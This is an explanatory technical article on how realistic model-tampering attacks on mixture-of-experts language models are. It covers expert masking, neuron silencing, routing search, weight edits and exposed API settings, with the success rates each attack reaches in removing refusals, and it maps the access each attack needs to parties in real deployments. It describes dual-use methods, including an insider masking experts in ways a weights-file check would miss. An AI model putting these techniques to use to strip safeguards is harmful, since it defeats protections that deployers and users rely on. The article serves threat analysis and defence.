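# Threat models for model-tampering attacks: judging whether an attack on a model's internals is realistic

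## What model tampering is, and who counts as inside the trust boundary

A model-tampering attack changes an AI model's internals, meaning its weights (the numbers it learned in training) or its activations (the intermediate values it computes while it runs). More familiar attacks work only through the text that a user types. Researchers have published many tampering attacks on large language models, and a growing number target mixture-of-experts models, in which only a few of many sub-networks process each piece of text.

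In *Large Language Lobotomy*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) switched off selected experts in eight openly available models, raising the average share of harmful requests they answered from 7.3% to 70.4%. To do this, an attacker has to run the model or break into the machines of whoever does; access to a chat window isn't enough. But someone who runs the model can already retrain it or replace it with one that never refused anything, so it isn't obvious what the attack gives them or whom it threatens.

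### How a language model computes, and why it refuses

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a long list of numbers and sends these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the lists with its own weights to produce new lists, called activations. After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses these scores to pick the next token. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass. The software adds the new token to the text and runs another pass, repeating until the answer is complete.

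The weights are stored in a file and stay the same from one pass to the next, while the activations depend on the text and last only as long as the software needs them. An attacker can edit the weights, in which case the change persists wherever the file is copied. He can also alter the activations during a pass, which is called an inference-time intervention. This leaves the file as the developer released it, so checking only the file would not reveal the tampering.

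Models learn to refuse in the later stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of internet text. *GateBreaker* (Wu, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rewards plausible text whether or not it is safe, so the model becomes able to describe harmful procedures. The developer then trains it further on examples of good answers, and often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pushes the model towards answers that people prefer. *GateBreaker* compares the result to a gatekeeper who blocks harmful content without removing the model's ability to produce it.

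*RASET* (2026), another paper on attacking mixture-of-experts models, reports that safety-trained models typically refuse using a small number of templates with highly repetitive openings. Behaviour this uniform could plausibly depend on a small part of the network, and the routing attacks assume that it does. If that assumption is right, an attacker only has to find and disable that part, without teaching the model anything.

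### Mixture-of-experts layers and expert masking

Each layer of a standard model has an attention part, which combines information across tokens, and a feed-forward network, which then processes each token's numbers separately. In a "dense" model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts layer instead has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that scores them for each token. Only the k highest-scoring experts run. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and runs two for each token, as *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026) describes. This design saves compute because a model can have many weights but use only a fraction of them on any one token.

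Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Models, Sparse Safety*, give the layer's output in a form that is easy to compute by hand. In slightly simplified notation:

$$y = \sum_{i \in S} w_i \, E_i(x), \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \in S} e^{z_j}}$$

Here x is the list of numbers that enters the layer for one token, z_i is the router's score for expert i, S is the set of the k experts with the highest scores, and E_i(x) is what expert i computes from x. The output y is a weighted sum over the chosen experts, and the weights w_i add up to one. (Some models compute the weights over all experts before they pick the top k. The numbers then differ, but the choice of experts doesn't.)

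An attacker can interfere with the router's choice of experts by adding a term to the scores before the router picks. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) describes most earlier routing attacks as changing an expert's score from z_i to z_i + δ_i. A finite δ_i makes the expert more or less likely to run. Expert masking sets δ_i to minus infinity, which guarantees that the expert never runs, because no score can be lower and e raised to minus infinity is zero.

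Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and expert 1 is mainly responsible for refusals. The second column shows the router's scores for one token.

| Expert | Score | Weight | Score with expert 1 masked | Weight with expert 1 masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.73 | −∞ | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.27 | 1.0 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | 0 |

Without the mask, the layer outputs 0.73·E₁(x) + 0.27·E₂(x), so expert 1 dominates. With the mask, it outputs 0.62·E₂(x) + 0.38·E₃(x). The layer still runs two experts, but one of them is expert 3, which the router had not selected for this token. Masking therefore always replaces the expert it removes, and the replacement may process the token poorly. This is why te Lintelo and colleagues stop adding experts to the mask once the output becomes incoherent. The altered output also feeds into later layers, whose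 routers may then select different experts.

A mask excludes expert 1 on every token, whatever scores the router computes, but subtracting a fixed amount from its score may exclude it only on some. Subtracting 2 lowers expert 1's score to 0 on this token, below expert 3's, so experts 2 and 3 run just as they did under the mask. On another token, expert 1 might score 5 and would still rank first with 3 after the subtraction.

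Real layers allow far more combinations of experts than this one. DeepSeek-V2-Lite runs 6 of 64 experts in each layer, which Jiang and colleagues calculate gives 74,974,368 possible selections. Many newer models also have shared experts, which process every token regardless of the router, so masking the router's scores doesn't affect them. Wu and colleagues get around this by silencing individual neurons inside experts, including shared ones. That requires at least as much control over the running model as masking does.

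### Tampering attacks and input attacks

The term "model tampering" comes from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which uses it for attacks that modify a model's weights or its latent (internal) activations. The paper contrasts these with input-space attacks, which search for a prompt that brings out the unwanted behaviour. Its weight-space attacks include pruning, which deletes weights, and several kinds of fine-tuning. Its input-space attacks range from human-written prompts to token strings found by an optimiser.

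Some attacks can fall on an unexpected side of the line between the two groups. Che and colleagues count embedding perturbation as tampering. An embedding is the list of numbers that represents a token at the input to the model's first layer. An attacker who changes it directly is in a sense attacking the input, but he can use values that no actual text produces. Fine-tuning through an API (the interface through which customers' programs call a hosted model) is the opposite case, since the customer can change the weights without ever holding them.

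Che and colleagues didn't run an expert-masking attack, but masking fits their definition of tampering because it overwrites the router's scores, which are intermediate values of the forward pass. Fei and colleagues' attack also exploits routing, but it isn't tampering because it tries to steer the router only through the wording of the prompt.

Papers of both kinds report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully, as scored by a stated judge. Jiang and colleagues define it as

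$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \text{Unsafe}(\text{answer to } q)$$

where Q is the set of test questions and Unsafe is 1 if the judge finds the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Their judge is GPT-4o, working from a published set of instructions. The judge matters a good deal. Fei and colleagues count an answer only if it also contains enough harmful information to be of use, so a model that drops its refusal and then rambles scores as a success under a looser judge and a failure under theirs. Two success rates are comparable only when the judge and the questions match. It also helps to know the rate for the untouched model, which is often above zero.

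An attack success rate (ASR) measures how well an attack works for someone in a position to carry it out. The threat model specifies who that might be.

### Threat models

A threat model describes what an adversary wants, knows and can do, and what is being protected. The first three parts match the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attackers by their goals, knowledge and capabilities.

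For generative models they list four goals. Three are old goals in computer security: making the system unavailable, making it perform wrongly, and extracting private information. The fourth is "misuse enablement", or getting around technical restrictions the system's owner has placed on its use. Routing attacks pursue this goal. The adversary in te Lintelo and colleagues' paper wants the model to answer requests it learned to refuse and to stay fluent and useful otherwise. The word "owner" fits badly when a person masks the experts of a downloaded model on his own machine, because the restrictions came from the developer and the person removing them owns the system.

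An attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box (they know the whole system), black-box (they know little or nothing beyond what ordinary use reveals) or gray-box (anything in between). Knowledge is easily confused with capability. GPT-OSS-20B is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and know its exact weights, but that gives them no control over a copy on someone else's server. Te Lintelo and colleagues blur the distinction by listing the ability to inspect and alter the routing under the adversary's knowledge. Inspecting a public model is easy, but altering the routing of a model that other people rely on is hard, and it belongs under capability.

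Vassilev and colleagues list four capabilities that an attacker of a generative model may have: controlling training data, querying the model, controlling outside resources that the model reads (such as web pages), and controlling the model itself. They define model control as the ability to modify the model's parameters (its weights). Read literally, this definition excludes expert masking, since a mask changes no parameter. The nearest match is "source code control", which they list only for predictive systems such as image classifiers. A threat model for a routing attack should therefore state explicitly that the adversary can change the computation while the model runs, because neither "white-box" nor NIST's "model control" specifies that ability.

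Vassilev and colleagues note that some services let customers with query access add a bias to the scores used to choose the next token. A routing attack uses the same arithmetic, adding a term to a list of scores before a choice is made. The customer can add the token bias but not the routing term, because the service offers only the first.

The last part of a threat model states what is being protected, and it is the part that papers most easily leave vague. Wu and colleagues place their adversary in "self-hosted malicious deployments or compromised serving environments", and give insiders and supply-chain attacks as examples of the latter. The technique is the same in both settings, but in a compromised serving environment the victim is the company that runs the model, while in a malicious deployment that company is the attacker and whatever needs protecting is outside the company.

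### Trust boundaries

A trust boundary is the line between those who may change a system's behaviour and those who may not. Operating-system vendors have had to draw such lines publicly because they must decide which reported flaws to patch. In its *Security Servicing Criteria for Windows* (first published in 2018, last revised in 2024), Microsoft defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains "with different levels of trust". By default, Microsoft does not patch a reported flaw unless it violates the purpose of a boundary or security feature and is severe enough.

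Under the criteria, if an ordinary program can tamper with the kernel, the core of the operating system, Microsoft treats that as a flaw to fix. But Microsoft recognises no boundary between an administrator and the main Windows kernel, because administrators control the device's security and can disable its protections anyway. An attack that starts with administrator rights therefore crosses no boundary. In a separate guide to bug severity, Microsoft says that administrator scenarios "do not have security concerns by definition". A person who masks experts on his own server seems to be in much the same position as that administrator.

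However, the same criteria treat the administrator as untrusted in other cases. Windows can keep code and data in an enclave, a protected region of memory, and Microsoft promises that code running outside the enclave, including code an administrator runs, can't tamper with the contents. Shielded virtual machines aim to protect a customer's data from malicious administrators of the host machine, but Microsoft doesn't commit to patching ways around that protection, partly because it depends on administrators being unable to compromise the kernel. Whether the administrator is trusted therefore depends on whose property is at stake, and a party can want a boundary that the technology does not yet enforce.

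This also explains why masking is not an attack in itself. The company running a model and the model's developers are entitled to change it, and both can use methods of this kind. *MASCing* (2026) presents masks as a tool for the company running the model. One mask hardens the model against jailbreaks (prompts that get around its refusals) spread over a conversation, another permits adult content, and a third stops it from giving political opinions. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a related method for developers, which aims to move hazardous knowledge into experts that can then be removed. On a Qwen3.5 model, the method cut the score on a test of hazardous biology knowledge from 83.2 to 32.4 and lowered the score on a general knowledge test by about five points.

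### The parties

Entitlement depends on role, and the same few roles come up in almost every deployment.

| Party | Role | What the role lets it change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | Trains the model and decides how it should behave | The original weights, including the trained refusals |
| Deployer | Runs the model; may or may not be the developer | Its copy of the weights, the serving software, the settings |
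| API customer | Builds a product on the deployer's service | Prompts and exposed settings, sometimes fine-tuning |
| End user | Uses the finished product | The text that he types |

An insider is someone with legitimate access to the developer's or deployer's systems who acts against that organization. An outsider, or external adversary, can use only the inputs and settings that the service exposes, and is often an API customer or end user acting in bad faith.

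Suppose a hosting company offers GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI developed, and a school-software firm builds a homework helper on the service. One of the host's engineers maintains the serving code. To the host, she is inside the trust boundary, because changing how the model runs is her job. But OpenAI trained the model to refuse certain requests and never authorized her to undo that, so she is outside OpenAI's boundary where the refusals are concerned, even though OpenAI cannot technically prevent her from changing the model once the weights are on the host's disks. The school-software firm trusts the host to serve the model it advertised. If the engineer masks a dozen of the model's experts, she also breaks that firm's trust, whether or not her manager told her to do it.

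The manager's instructions to her do matter to the host. If she acted on her own, she is an insider and her employer is among the victims, but if she acted on orders, the host is the adversary. In that case, an audit of its staff would find an employee following orders. The harm to the students is the same either way, and nothing they type could have caused or prevented it.

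## List the access the attack requires

The host's engineer can mask experts because she maintains the serving code. Papers on routing attacks rarely describe a person like her. Most have a short threat-model paragraph that calls the adversary "white-box" and names a few things he can and can't do. A reader has to turn that description into a list of specific powers before checking whether any real person fits it.

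### Five questions for a threat-model paragraph

1. Does the attacker only read the model's internal values, or does he also change them?
2. Which values does he need: the router's scores, other activations, or the weights?
3. Does he make one change and leave it in place, or choose a new one for each request?
4. Does he want to alter the answers to his own requests or to other people's?
5. Which of these powers does he need on the live target (the running copy whose answers he wants to change), and which only while he prepares the attack?

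The last question often matters most, because "white-box" doesn't separate reading a public copy from changing a live one.

Te Lintelo and colleagues attacked GPT-OSS-20B, the model that the hosting company offered in the earlier example, and raised the attack success rate from 1.6% to 86.3%, the highest rate on any of their eight models. Under their threat model, the adversary can see the architecture and the router's scores, watch the routing, and mask experts during the forward pass, but he can't fine-tune the model or change its stored weights. This answers the first two questions, since he both reads and writes, and he writes router scores. The threat model doesn't specify whose requests he attacks or what he needs on the live target, so those answers have to come from the method.

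The method has two phases. In the preparation phase, te Lintelo and colleagues collected 390 harmful prompts and had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, write a harmless twin for each in nearly the same words. Without the twins, a phrase common to the harmful prompts could make the experts that process it look like the source of refusals. They recorded which experts the router picked for each token and trained a small classifier to predict from this record alone whether the model would refuse the prompt. For GPT-OSS-20B, the classifier was right on 94.1% of held-out prompts. They then ranked the experts by how strongly each had pushed the classifier towards "refusal".

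In the second phase, the attacker masks the top-ranked expert and asks his question. If the model refuses, he masks the next expert as well and asks again. An expert is one sub-network in one layer, and GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers, or 768 in all. The success rate peaked with about 182 of them (23.7%) masked.

The access list for this attack looks like this:

| Power | To prepare the attack | On the live target |
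| --- | --- | --- |
| Read which experts run | Needed | Not needed |
| Change the router's scores | Not needed | Needed, in any layer |
| See the model's answers | Not needed | Needed, to notice refusals |
| Enlarge the mask between attempts | Not needed | Needed to reach 86.3% |
| Change the weights | Not needed | Not needed |

The required access differs from the published threat model in two ways. The attacker can rank the experts on his own copy of the model, so he doesn't have to monitor the live target's routing. He also needs to see each answer and try again with a larger mask, which the threat model leaves out.

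### What the attacker has to change

GateBreaker, which Wu and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in 2026, silences neurons inside the experts instead of changing the router scores. The adversary, either a malicious host or someone inside a compromised server, can observe the model's internal values and insert "lightweight runtime hooks", small pieces of code that run at a chosen point in the forward pass. The adversary can't fine-tune the model or change its configuration.

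GateBreaker starts with the experts that the router uses most on harmful prompts. Wu and colleagues select three times as many experts in each layer as the model runs per token (12 of 32 for GPT-OSS-20B). Within these experts, they compare each neuron's average activation on harmful and harmless prompts. The hooks set a neuron to zero if its difference is more than two standard deviations above the average for that expert, which affects an average of 2.6% of the neurons in the targeted layers. The success rate rises from 7.4% to 64.9% across eight models, and from 1.6% to 80.2% on GPT-OSS-20B. When the hooks zero neurons in only the first half of the layers, the success rate on GPT-OSS-20B is 33.9%, so the attacker needs access to most of the network.

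An attack that uses a "lightweight hook" still requires the attacker to run their own code inside the serving process, so that belongs on the access list. The code of GPT-OSS-20B, for example, merges routing and expert computation into one step, with no convenient point at which to attach a hook. Wu and colleagues rewired that part of the running model to get at the values, and did similar work on several other models. They add that an attack on a single model wouldn't need their general patching scheme. It would still need the attacker's code in the serving process. Activation steering, which *MASCing* describes, needs the same access because it adds a fixed list of numbers to the channel that carries activations from layer to layer.

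Attacks on the weights require a different kind of access. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a study of a 320-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, distinguishes interventions on activations from an edit to the weights that requires no training. *RASET* also changes weights, by fine-tuning selected experts. The attacker has to write to the weights file once, and none of his code needs to run afterward. He could therefore be someone who has never touched the serving software, such as a person who supplies the file, but comparing the file with the developer's original would reveal the change.

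Some changes to routing require even less access than a hook. *SafeStart* (2026) examines what happens to safety when an operator runs fewer experts per token to save computation. Its simplest condition required only overriding an existing setting in the serving software, while the others required a small patch to the code that selects experts. Someone who can edit the configuration but not the code could therefore reduce the number of experts, but couldn't choose which ones to exclude, as masking requires.

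*SafeStart* also has a well-written threat model. It assigns each power to a named party, so a reader can fill in most of the access list from it. The operator has checked the cost-saving method on accuracy benchmarks and means no harm. The user who sends harmful requests has no access to the weights, routing or serving configuration. He doesn't know that the operator uses the method, and he doesn't choose the batch (the group of requests that the server processes together).

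### What the attacker can prepare on a copy

Two attacks from 2025 established the basic approach of finding the important experts and then switching them off. In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) compared plain harmful requests with jailbreak versions of the same requests. They took an expert to be involved in refusing if it was among the most active on the plain requests but not on the jailbreaks. To avoid picking experts by chance, they repeated the count on several random samples and kept only the experts that appeared every time.

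Masking 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B lowered its refusal rate on harmful requests from 93.6% to 71.6%. Masking between two and five experts in each of three other models lowered their rates by about 20 points. Refusal rates don't show how many of the new answers were harmful. The jailbreak prompts alone lowered the unmodified Qwen model's refusal rate more than masking did, to 45.2%. Lai and colleagues present the work as an analysis of where safety resides in a model and name no adversary. Later papers treated the method as an attack. When Wu and colleagues ran it on their eight models, it succeeded 29.9% of the time on average, and only 6.4% of the time on GPT-OSS-20B.

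*Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) introduced SteerMoE, which compares how often each expert runs on paired inputs that show opposite behaviours, such as a safe and an unsafe answer, then switches experts on or off during inference. In tests on six models, this raised safety scores by up to 20%. When used to reduce safety, it lowered safety by 41%, or by 100% when combined with existing jailbreak prompts. As with the masks in *MASCing*, the same write access can be used to make a model more or less safe.

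In all these methods, the attacker gathers his information before he tampers with the target. If the target is a public model, he can do this on his own hardware. If it is a private model fine-tuned from a public one, he may be able to prepare on the public version. Wu and colleagues took the neurons they had found in GPT-OSS-20B and zeroed the same ones in three models that others had derived from it. The attack's success rate rose from 0.9% to 73.2% on a mathematics model, from 0% to 84.0% on a marketing model, and from 0% to 82.4% on an Italian model. Transfer was weaker on a reasoning model in the Qwen3 family, where the rate rose from 6.1% to 32.3%.

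Keeping a fine-tuned version of an open model secret therefore gives a company little protection. Wu and colleagues describe the attacker in this case as having "only constrained access" to the derived model. That phrase is easy to misread, because although the attacker no longer needs to study the derived model, he still needs to set its neurons to zero while it runs, which no customer of a hosted service can do.

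### One change for everyone, or a new one for each question

The 86.3% on GPT-OSS-20B depends on retrying. Te Lintelo and colleagues also tested "one-shot silencing", in which the attacker masks a set share of the top-ranked experts without retrying. Masking 10% of the experts they had linked to refusals gave 0.9%, slightly below the untouched model. Masking 20% gave 23.4%, and masking 40% gave 59.7%.

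They explain the gap by observing that a larger mask isn't always better. A model may answer a given question harmfully with 10% of the experts masked, harmlessly with 15%, and incoherently with 20%. The adaptive attack can stop at whichever size works for each question, while a fixed mask has to suit all of them. The comparison isn't quite even, since the adaptive attack peaked with 52.4% of the refusal-linked experts masked and the largest fixed mask covered 40%. A larger fixed mask might have done better on GPT-OSS-20B, but it might also have made the output incoherent. That happened on DeepSeek-MoE-16B, where going from 20% to 40% cut the success rate from 50.0% to zero.

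Which figure applies depends on whether the attacker is targeting his own requests or other people's. If he types the questions himself, he can retry until he gets an answer, so 86.3% applies. If he tampers with a server so that it misbehaves for everyone else, he would normally install one mask and leave it running, so the evidence supports 59.7% at most. He could instead program the server to detect refusals and rerun those requests with larger masks, but this would take more computation and slow down the answers, making the tampering easier to notice.

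F-SOUR (Jiang et al., ICML 2026) takes the tailoring much further by searching for a separate route through the experts for every question. It starts with a harmful text the attacker wants the model to produce, then works through the question token by token and layer by layer. At each step it tries a random choice of experts and keeps the choice if it makes the target text more likely. Once the target is likely enough, or the search reaches the last layer of the last token, the model writes its answer and GPT-4o-mini judges whether it is harmful. If not, the search starts over, up to five attempts in all.

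On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, the average success rate over four models rose from 16% to 90%. The attack requires many forward passes. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a typical question has about 22 tokens and passes through 25 layers with routers, so there are 550 places to try. The search allows up to 10 random choices at each place, so a single attempt can take 5,500 trials, though the search often stops sooner.

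Jiang and colleagues write in their introduction that "a user could exploit the route itself". In their threat model, this user can read the per-layer routing scores and apply a different mask at each token and layer. A customer of a hosted service can do neither, so the "user" must be someone who runs the model themselves. They acknowledge that the need for routing scores may limit the attack on closed APIs, but even if an API showed every score, the attacker would also need to be able to overwrite them.

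Jiang and colleagues also describe a simpler attack that suits a compromised server better. It identifies the few layers whose routers matter most for safety and fixes which experts those layers use, whatever the question. With five layers fixed, the average success rate is 55%, and on DeepSeek-V2-Lite it rises from 15% to 79%. The attacker doesn't need to know the questions in advance. Expert choices found with a different set of harmful requests still reached a 69% success rate on that model.

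The table separates the attacks that use one fixed change from those that adapt to each question.

| Attack | What it changes on the live target | Adapts to each question? | Average success rate, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| te Lintelo and colleagues, growing mask | Router scores | Yes | 7.3% → 70.4% |
| te Lintelo and colleagues, fixed mask of 20% | Router scores | No | 7.3% → 27.5% |
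| Wu and colleagues | Neurons inside experts | No | 7.4% → 64.9% |
| Jiang and colleagues, F-SOUR | Router scores at each token and layer | Yes | 16% → 90% |
| Jiang and colleagues, fixed route | Router scores in five layers | No | 16% → 55% |

Jiang and colleagues used different models, questions and judges from the other two groups, so their rows are comparable only with each other. The first three rows cover the same eight models, and their ranking depends on the attacker's access. Te Lintelo and colleagues report that their attack beats GateBreaker on six of the eight models, but that result assumes the attacker can retry. If the attacker has to install a single change, GateBreaker is far ahead. It would stay ahead even if the attacker picked the best of the three fixed mask sizes for each model, which would bring the average for Te Lintelo and colleagues' attack to about 37%.

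### What the averages hide

The 70.4% average includes one clear failure. On Phi-3.5-MoE, te Lintelo and colleagues' attack reached only 29.4% because the model became incoherent before it stopped refusing. They conclude that the experts involved in refusals are also used for general language processing in this model. GateBreaker, which removes single neurons and leaves the rest of the expert running, reached 56.5% on the same model.

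On Mixtral-8x7B, the attack succeeded on 83.1% of requests, but only after masking 47.7% of the model's experts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's safety depends on a few experts. The attack may also work partly by damaging the model in general. To check this, te Lintelo and colleagues masked the same number of experts at random. On Mixtral, random masking succeeded on 34.7% of requests, compared with 11.9% for the unmodified model. Its success rate averaged 16.9% across all eight models and was 15.9% on GPT-OSS-20B, the running case, so most of the effect there comes from choosing the right experts.

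Half of the test questions came from the collection of prompts that te Lintelo and colleagues had built to find the experts. If the classifier had already trained on some of those questions, the attack would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

An average score can also hide damage to the model's other abilities. GPT-OSS-20B's average over five standard tests drops by only half a point, but its score falls from 75.9% to 66.9% on ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, and from 82.0% to 64.8% on OpenBookQA, another science test. A gain of almost 20 points on RTE, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, offsets most of these losses. The untouched model scored only 56.3% on RTE, where guessing would give 50%. Masking a quarter of a model's experts is unlikely to make it better at logic, so the low starting score may reflect how the questions were posed.

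Such scores can't be compared across papers. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS-20B scores 39.1% on ARC before their attack and 38.5% after it, which makes the attack look almost harmless. But te Lintelo and colleagues got 75.9% from the same unmodified model on a test of the same name. When a setup brings out so little of the model's ability, the score has less room to fall after an attack.

The loss matters more in some threat models than in others. A person who wants answers to his own harmful questions may not care whether the model gets worse at school science, as long as those answers are good. Someone who tampers with a company's server has to worry that customers will notice. The fixed five-layer route on DeepSeek-V2-Lite barely changed the model's scores on TruthfulQA, a test of general questions, but it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 56% to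 34%. Customers of a homework service would probably soon complain about a drop that large.

### Powers that the threat models withhold

In these papers, the adversary controls the running computation but leaves the weights unchanged. Te Lintelo and colleagues rule out fine-tuning and permanent changes, and Wu and colleagues also rule out fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues are less strict. Their attack doesn't change the weights or training data, but they don't claim that the adversary couldn't do so.

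The prohibition on changing the weights makes little sense for someone who hosts the model, since they can retrain it whenever they like. This is less certain on a compromised server, but code that can rewrite activations during a forward pass can usually reach the weights too, since they sit in the same process's memory. Te Lintelo and colleagues concede in their ethics discussion that adversaries with white-box access "already possess methods to remove safety", and give fine-tuning as the example.

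The most charitable reading of "cannot fine-tune" is "doesn't need to". That is useful to know, because Te Lintelo and colleagues argue that fine-tuning takes significant computing power and data, and that an attack without it lowers the barrier. But it describes the resources an attack needs, so it should be listed separately from limits on what the adversary can do. An access list should give "not needed" as the default entry for the weights and use "not possible" only next to whatever makes it impossible.

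Some deployments would detect a change to the weights but not to the serving code. Suppose the host compares the weights file with OpenAI's original every time the server starts, and a separate team controls the check. The engineer couldn't load a fine-tuned version of GPT-OSS-20B without setting off the check, but she could still add a mask to the serving code. She would fit te Lintelo and colleagues' description of an adversary fairly well. None of the three threat models mentions a check of this kind.

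## Find who holds that access in a real deployment

Only the host's staff can mask experts in the copy of GPT-OSS-20B that runs the homework helper. A student who downloads the same model to a laptop, though, can mask any of its experts. The attack requires the same access in both cases, but different people have it, so the next step is to find out who in a particular deployment has each kind of access on the list.

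Four arrangements cover most cases. People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, or a hosting company can run it for customers. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model through an API. Some developers also let customers fine-tune the model through the API.

| Power | Open-weight model run by its user | Open-weight model on a third-party host | Closed model behind an API | Closed model with a fine-tuning API |
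| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send inputs | User | Host, customers | Deployer, customers | Deployer, customers |
| Set sampling options | User | Host; customers if the host allows it | Deployer; customers on some models | Deployer; customers on some models |
| Read token probabilities | User | Host; customers if the host allows it | Deployer; customers on some models | Deployer; customers on some models |
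| Change activations or routing | User | Host | Deployer | Deployer |
| Change weights | User | Host | Deployer | Deployer; customers indirectly, through training examples |

Te Lintelo and colleagues describe their white-box attacker as the most capable adversary "in the context of open-weight" models. That description fits the user in the first column and the host in the second, but not the host's customers.

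Developers usually deploy their own closed models, but cloud companies also run them. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list two ways to use Claude on Google Cloud, one managed by Anthropic and one by Google. Amazon also offers Claude, on infrastructure that Anthropic described in April 2026 as having "zero operator access". If this works as the phrase suggests, Amazon's staff can't access the running model even though Amazon owns the machines. A threat model for a closed system should therefore name the company that operates the system and specify what that company's staff can access.

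Fine-tuning through an API gives customers less control than the last row might suggest. The customer supplies example conversations, and the deployer does the training. The customer can steer the model's behaviour but can't set a particular weight or pick which experts to train, as the *RASET* attack requires.

### Exposed settings

Serving software has many settings that only the operator uses. Once a service accepts one of them as a field in a customer's request, every customer can control that setting, and a malicious customer could try to attack the model through it.

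If the host of GPT-OSS-20B let customers list experts to exclude, any customer could change the router's scores, read the answer and try again with a larger mask. The attack by te Lintelo and colleagues needs no other access to the live target. An attack that only an insider could carry out would become available to anyone with an account, even though the model and the method hadn't changed. The students still couldn't use it unless the school-software firm passed the setting on to them.

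Providers have never offered most customers anything this powerful, but they have offered several settings that affect refusals and have recently been removing some of them.

### Temperature and repeated sampling

To pick the next token, the serving software converts the model's scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how strongly the scores influence the draw:

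$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here s_i is the score of token i and p_i is its probability. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. A related setting, top-p, restricts the draw to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough for their probabilities to add up to a chosen total.

Suppose a model can begin its reply to a harmful request only with a refusal, which scores 4, or a compliant opening, which scores 0. At a temperature of 1, it complies 1.8% of the time. At 2, the highest value in OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion*, it complies 11.9% of the time. An attacker who asks 20 times has a 30% chance of getting at least one compliant opening at a temperature of 1 and a 92% chance at 2.

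Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) based an attack on this effect in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*. They tried many combinations of sampling settings on each harmful question and kept the most harmful answer. They reported that this raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to more than 95% across 11 open models. Anyone running those models could choose the settings, and at the time customers of the large commercial APIs could usually set the temperature too.

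Customers of the newest closed models often can't change the sampling settings. In *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI tells customers to remove temperature and top-p from their requests unless they set reasoning effort to "none", which turns off the working that a model writes for itself before it answers. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't support "none", so customers can't use temperature or top-p on either model. They can still use both settings on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna by turning reasoning off.

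Anthropic made a similar change one model at a time. Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, released in April, May and June 2026, return an error if a request sets temperature or top-p to a non-default value. In August, Anthropic also removed these parameters from version 1.0 of its Python library. An attacker can send requests without the library, so only a check on the server prevents them from changing these settings. Older models may not have that check, since a November 2026 entry on watermarks refers to Sonnet 4.6 requests with a non-default temperature.

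These changes make Huang and colleagues' attack harder but still possible, because an attacker can send the same question repeatedly at the default temperature. OpenAI's API reference lists a field that requests up to 128 answers to one prompt, although support for its fields varies by model. In the two-opening example, fixing the temperature at 1 cuts the attacker's chance of success over 20 attempts from 92% to 30%, but about 120 more attempts would bring it back to 92% if the service doesn't notice them.

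### Token biases and log-probabilities

A token bias, which OpenAI calls `logit_bias`, adds a number between −100 and 100 to a token's score before sampling. According to OpenAI's reference, a value near −100 should ban the token and a value near 100 should force it. In the example above, a bias of −100 on the refusal would leave only the compliant opening. Real models can word a refusal in many ways, but they mostly use the few templates that *RASET* found, so biasing a few tokens could reduce refusals.

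Some services expose log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which let customers see how close the model came to choosing a different token. According to OpenAI's reference, customers can request them for up to 20 alternatives at each position. An attacker who changes a prompt slightly can use them to tell whether the change brought the model closer to complying, rather than only whether it refused.

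Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used this information in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They searched for random changes to the end of a prompt that raised the log-probability of a compliant first word. With GPT-4 as the judge, they reported a 100% success rate on several models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Their attack changes only the text of the prompt, but it relies on a setting that the provider chose to offer.

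Two API settings can also reveal more together than either does alone. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) combined token biases with log-probabilities to work out the last layer of weights in two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for under $20. OpenAI probably had not meant to let customers read weights when it exposed those settings. OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response to the attack.

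Microsoft hosts OpenAI models for its own customers, and its 2025 documentation listed log-probabilities and token biases among the parameters that reasoning models didn't support. OpenAI's GPT-6 guide restricts log-probabilities in the same way as temperature. Its list of parameters to remove doesn't include token biases, and the general API reference still describes them, so the documentation doesn't make clear which GPT-6 models accept them.

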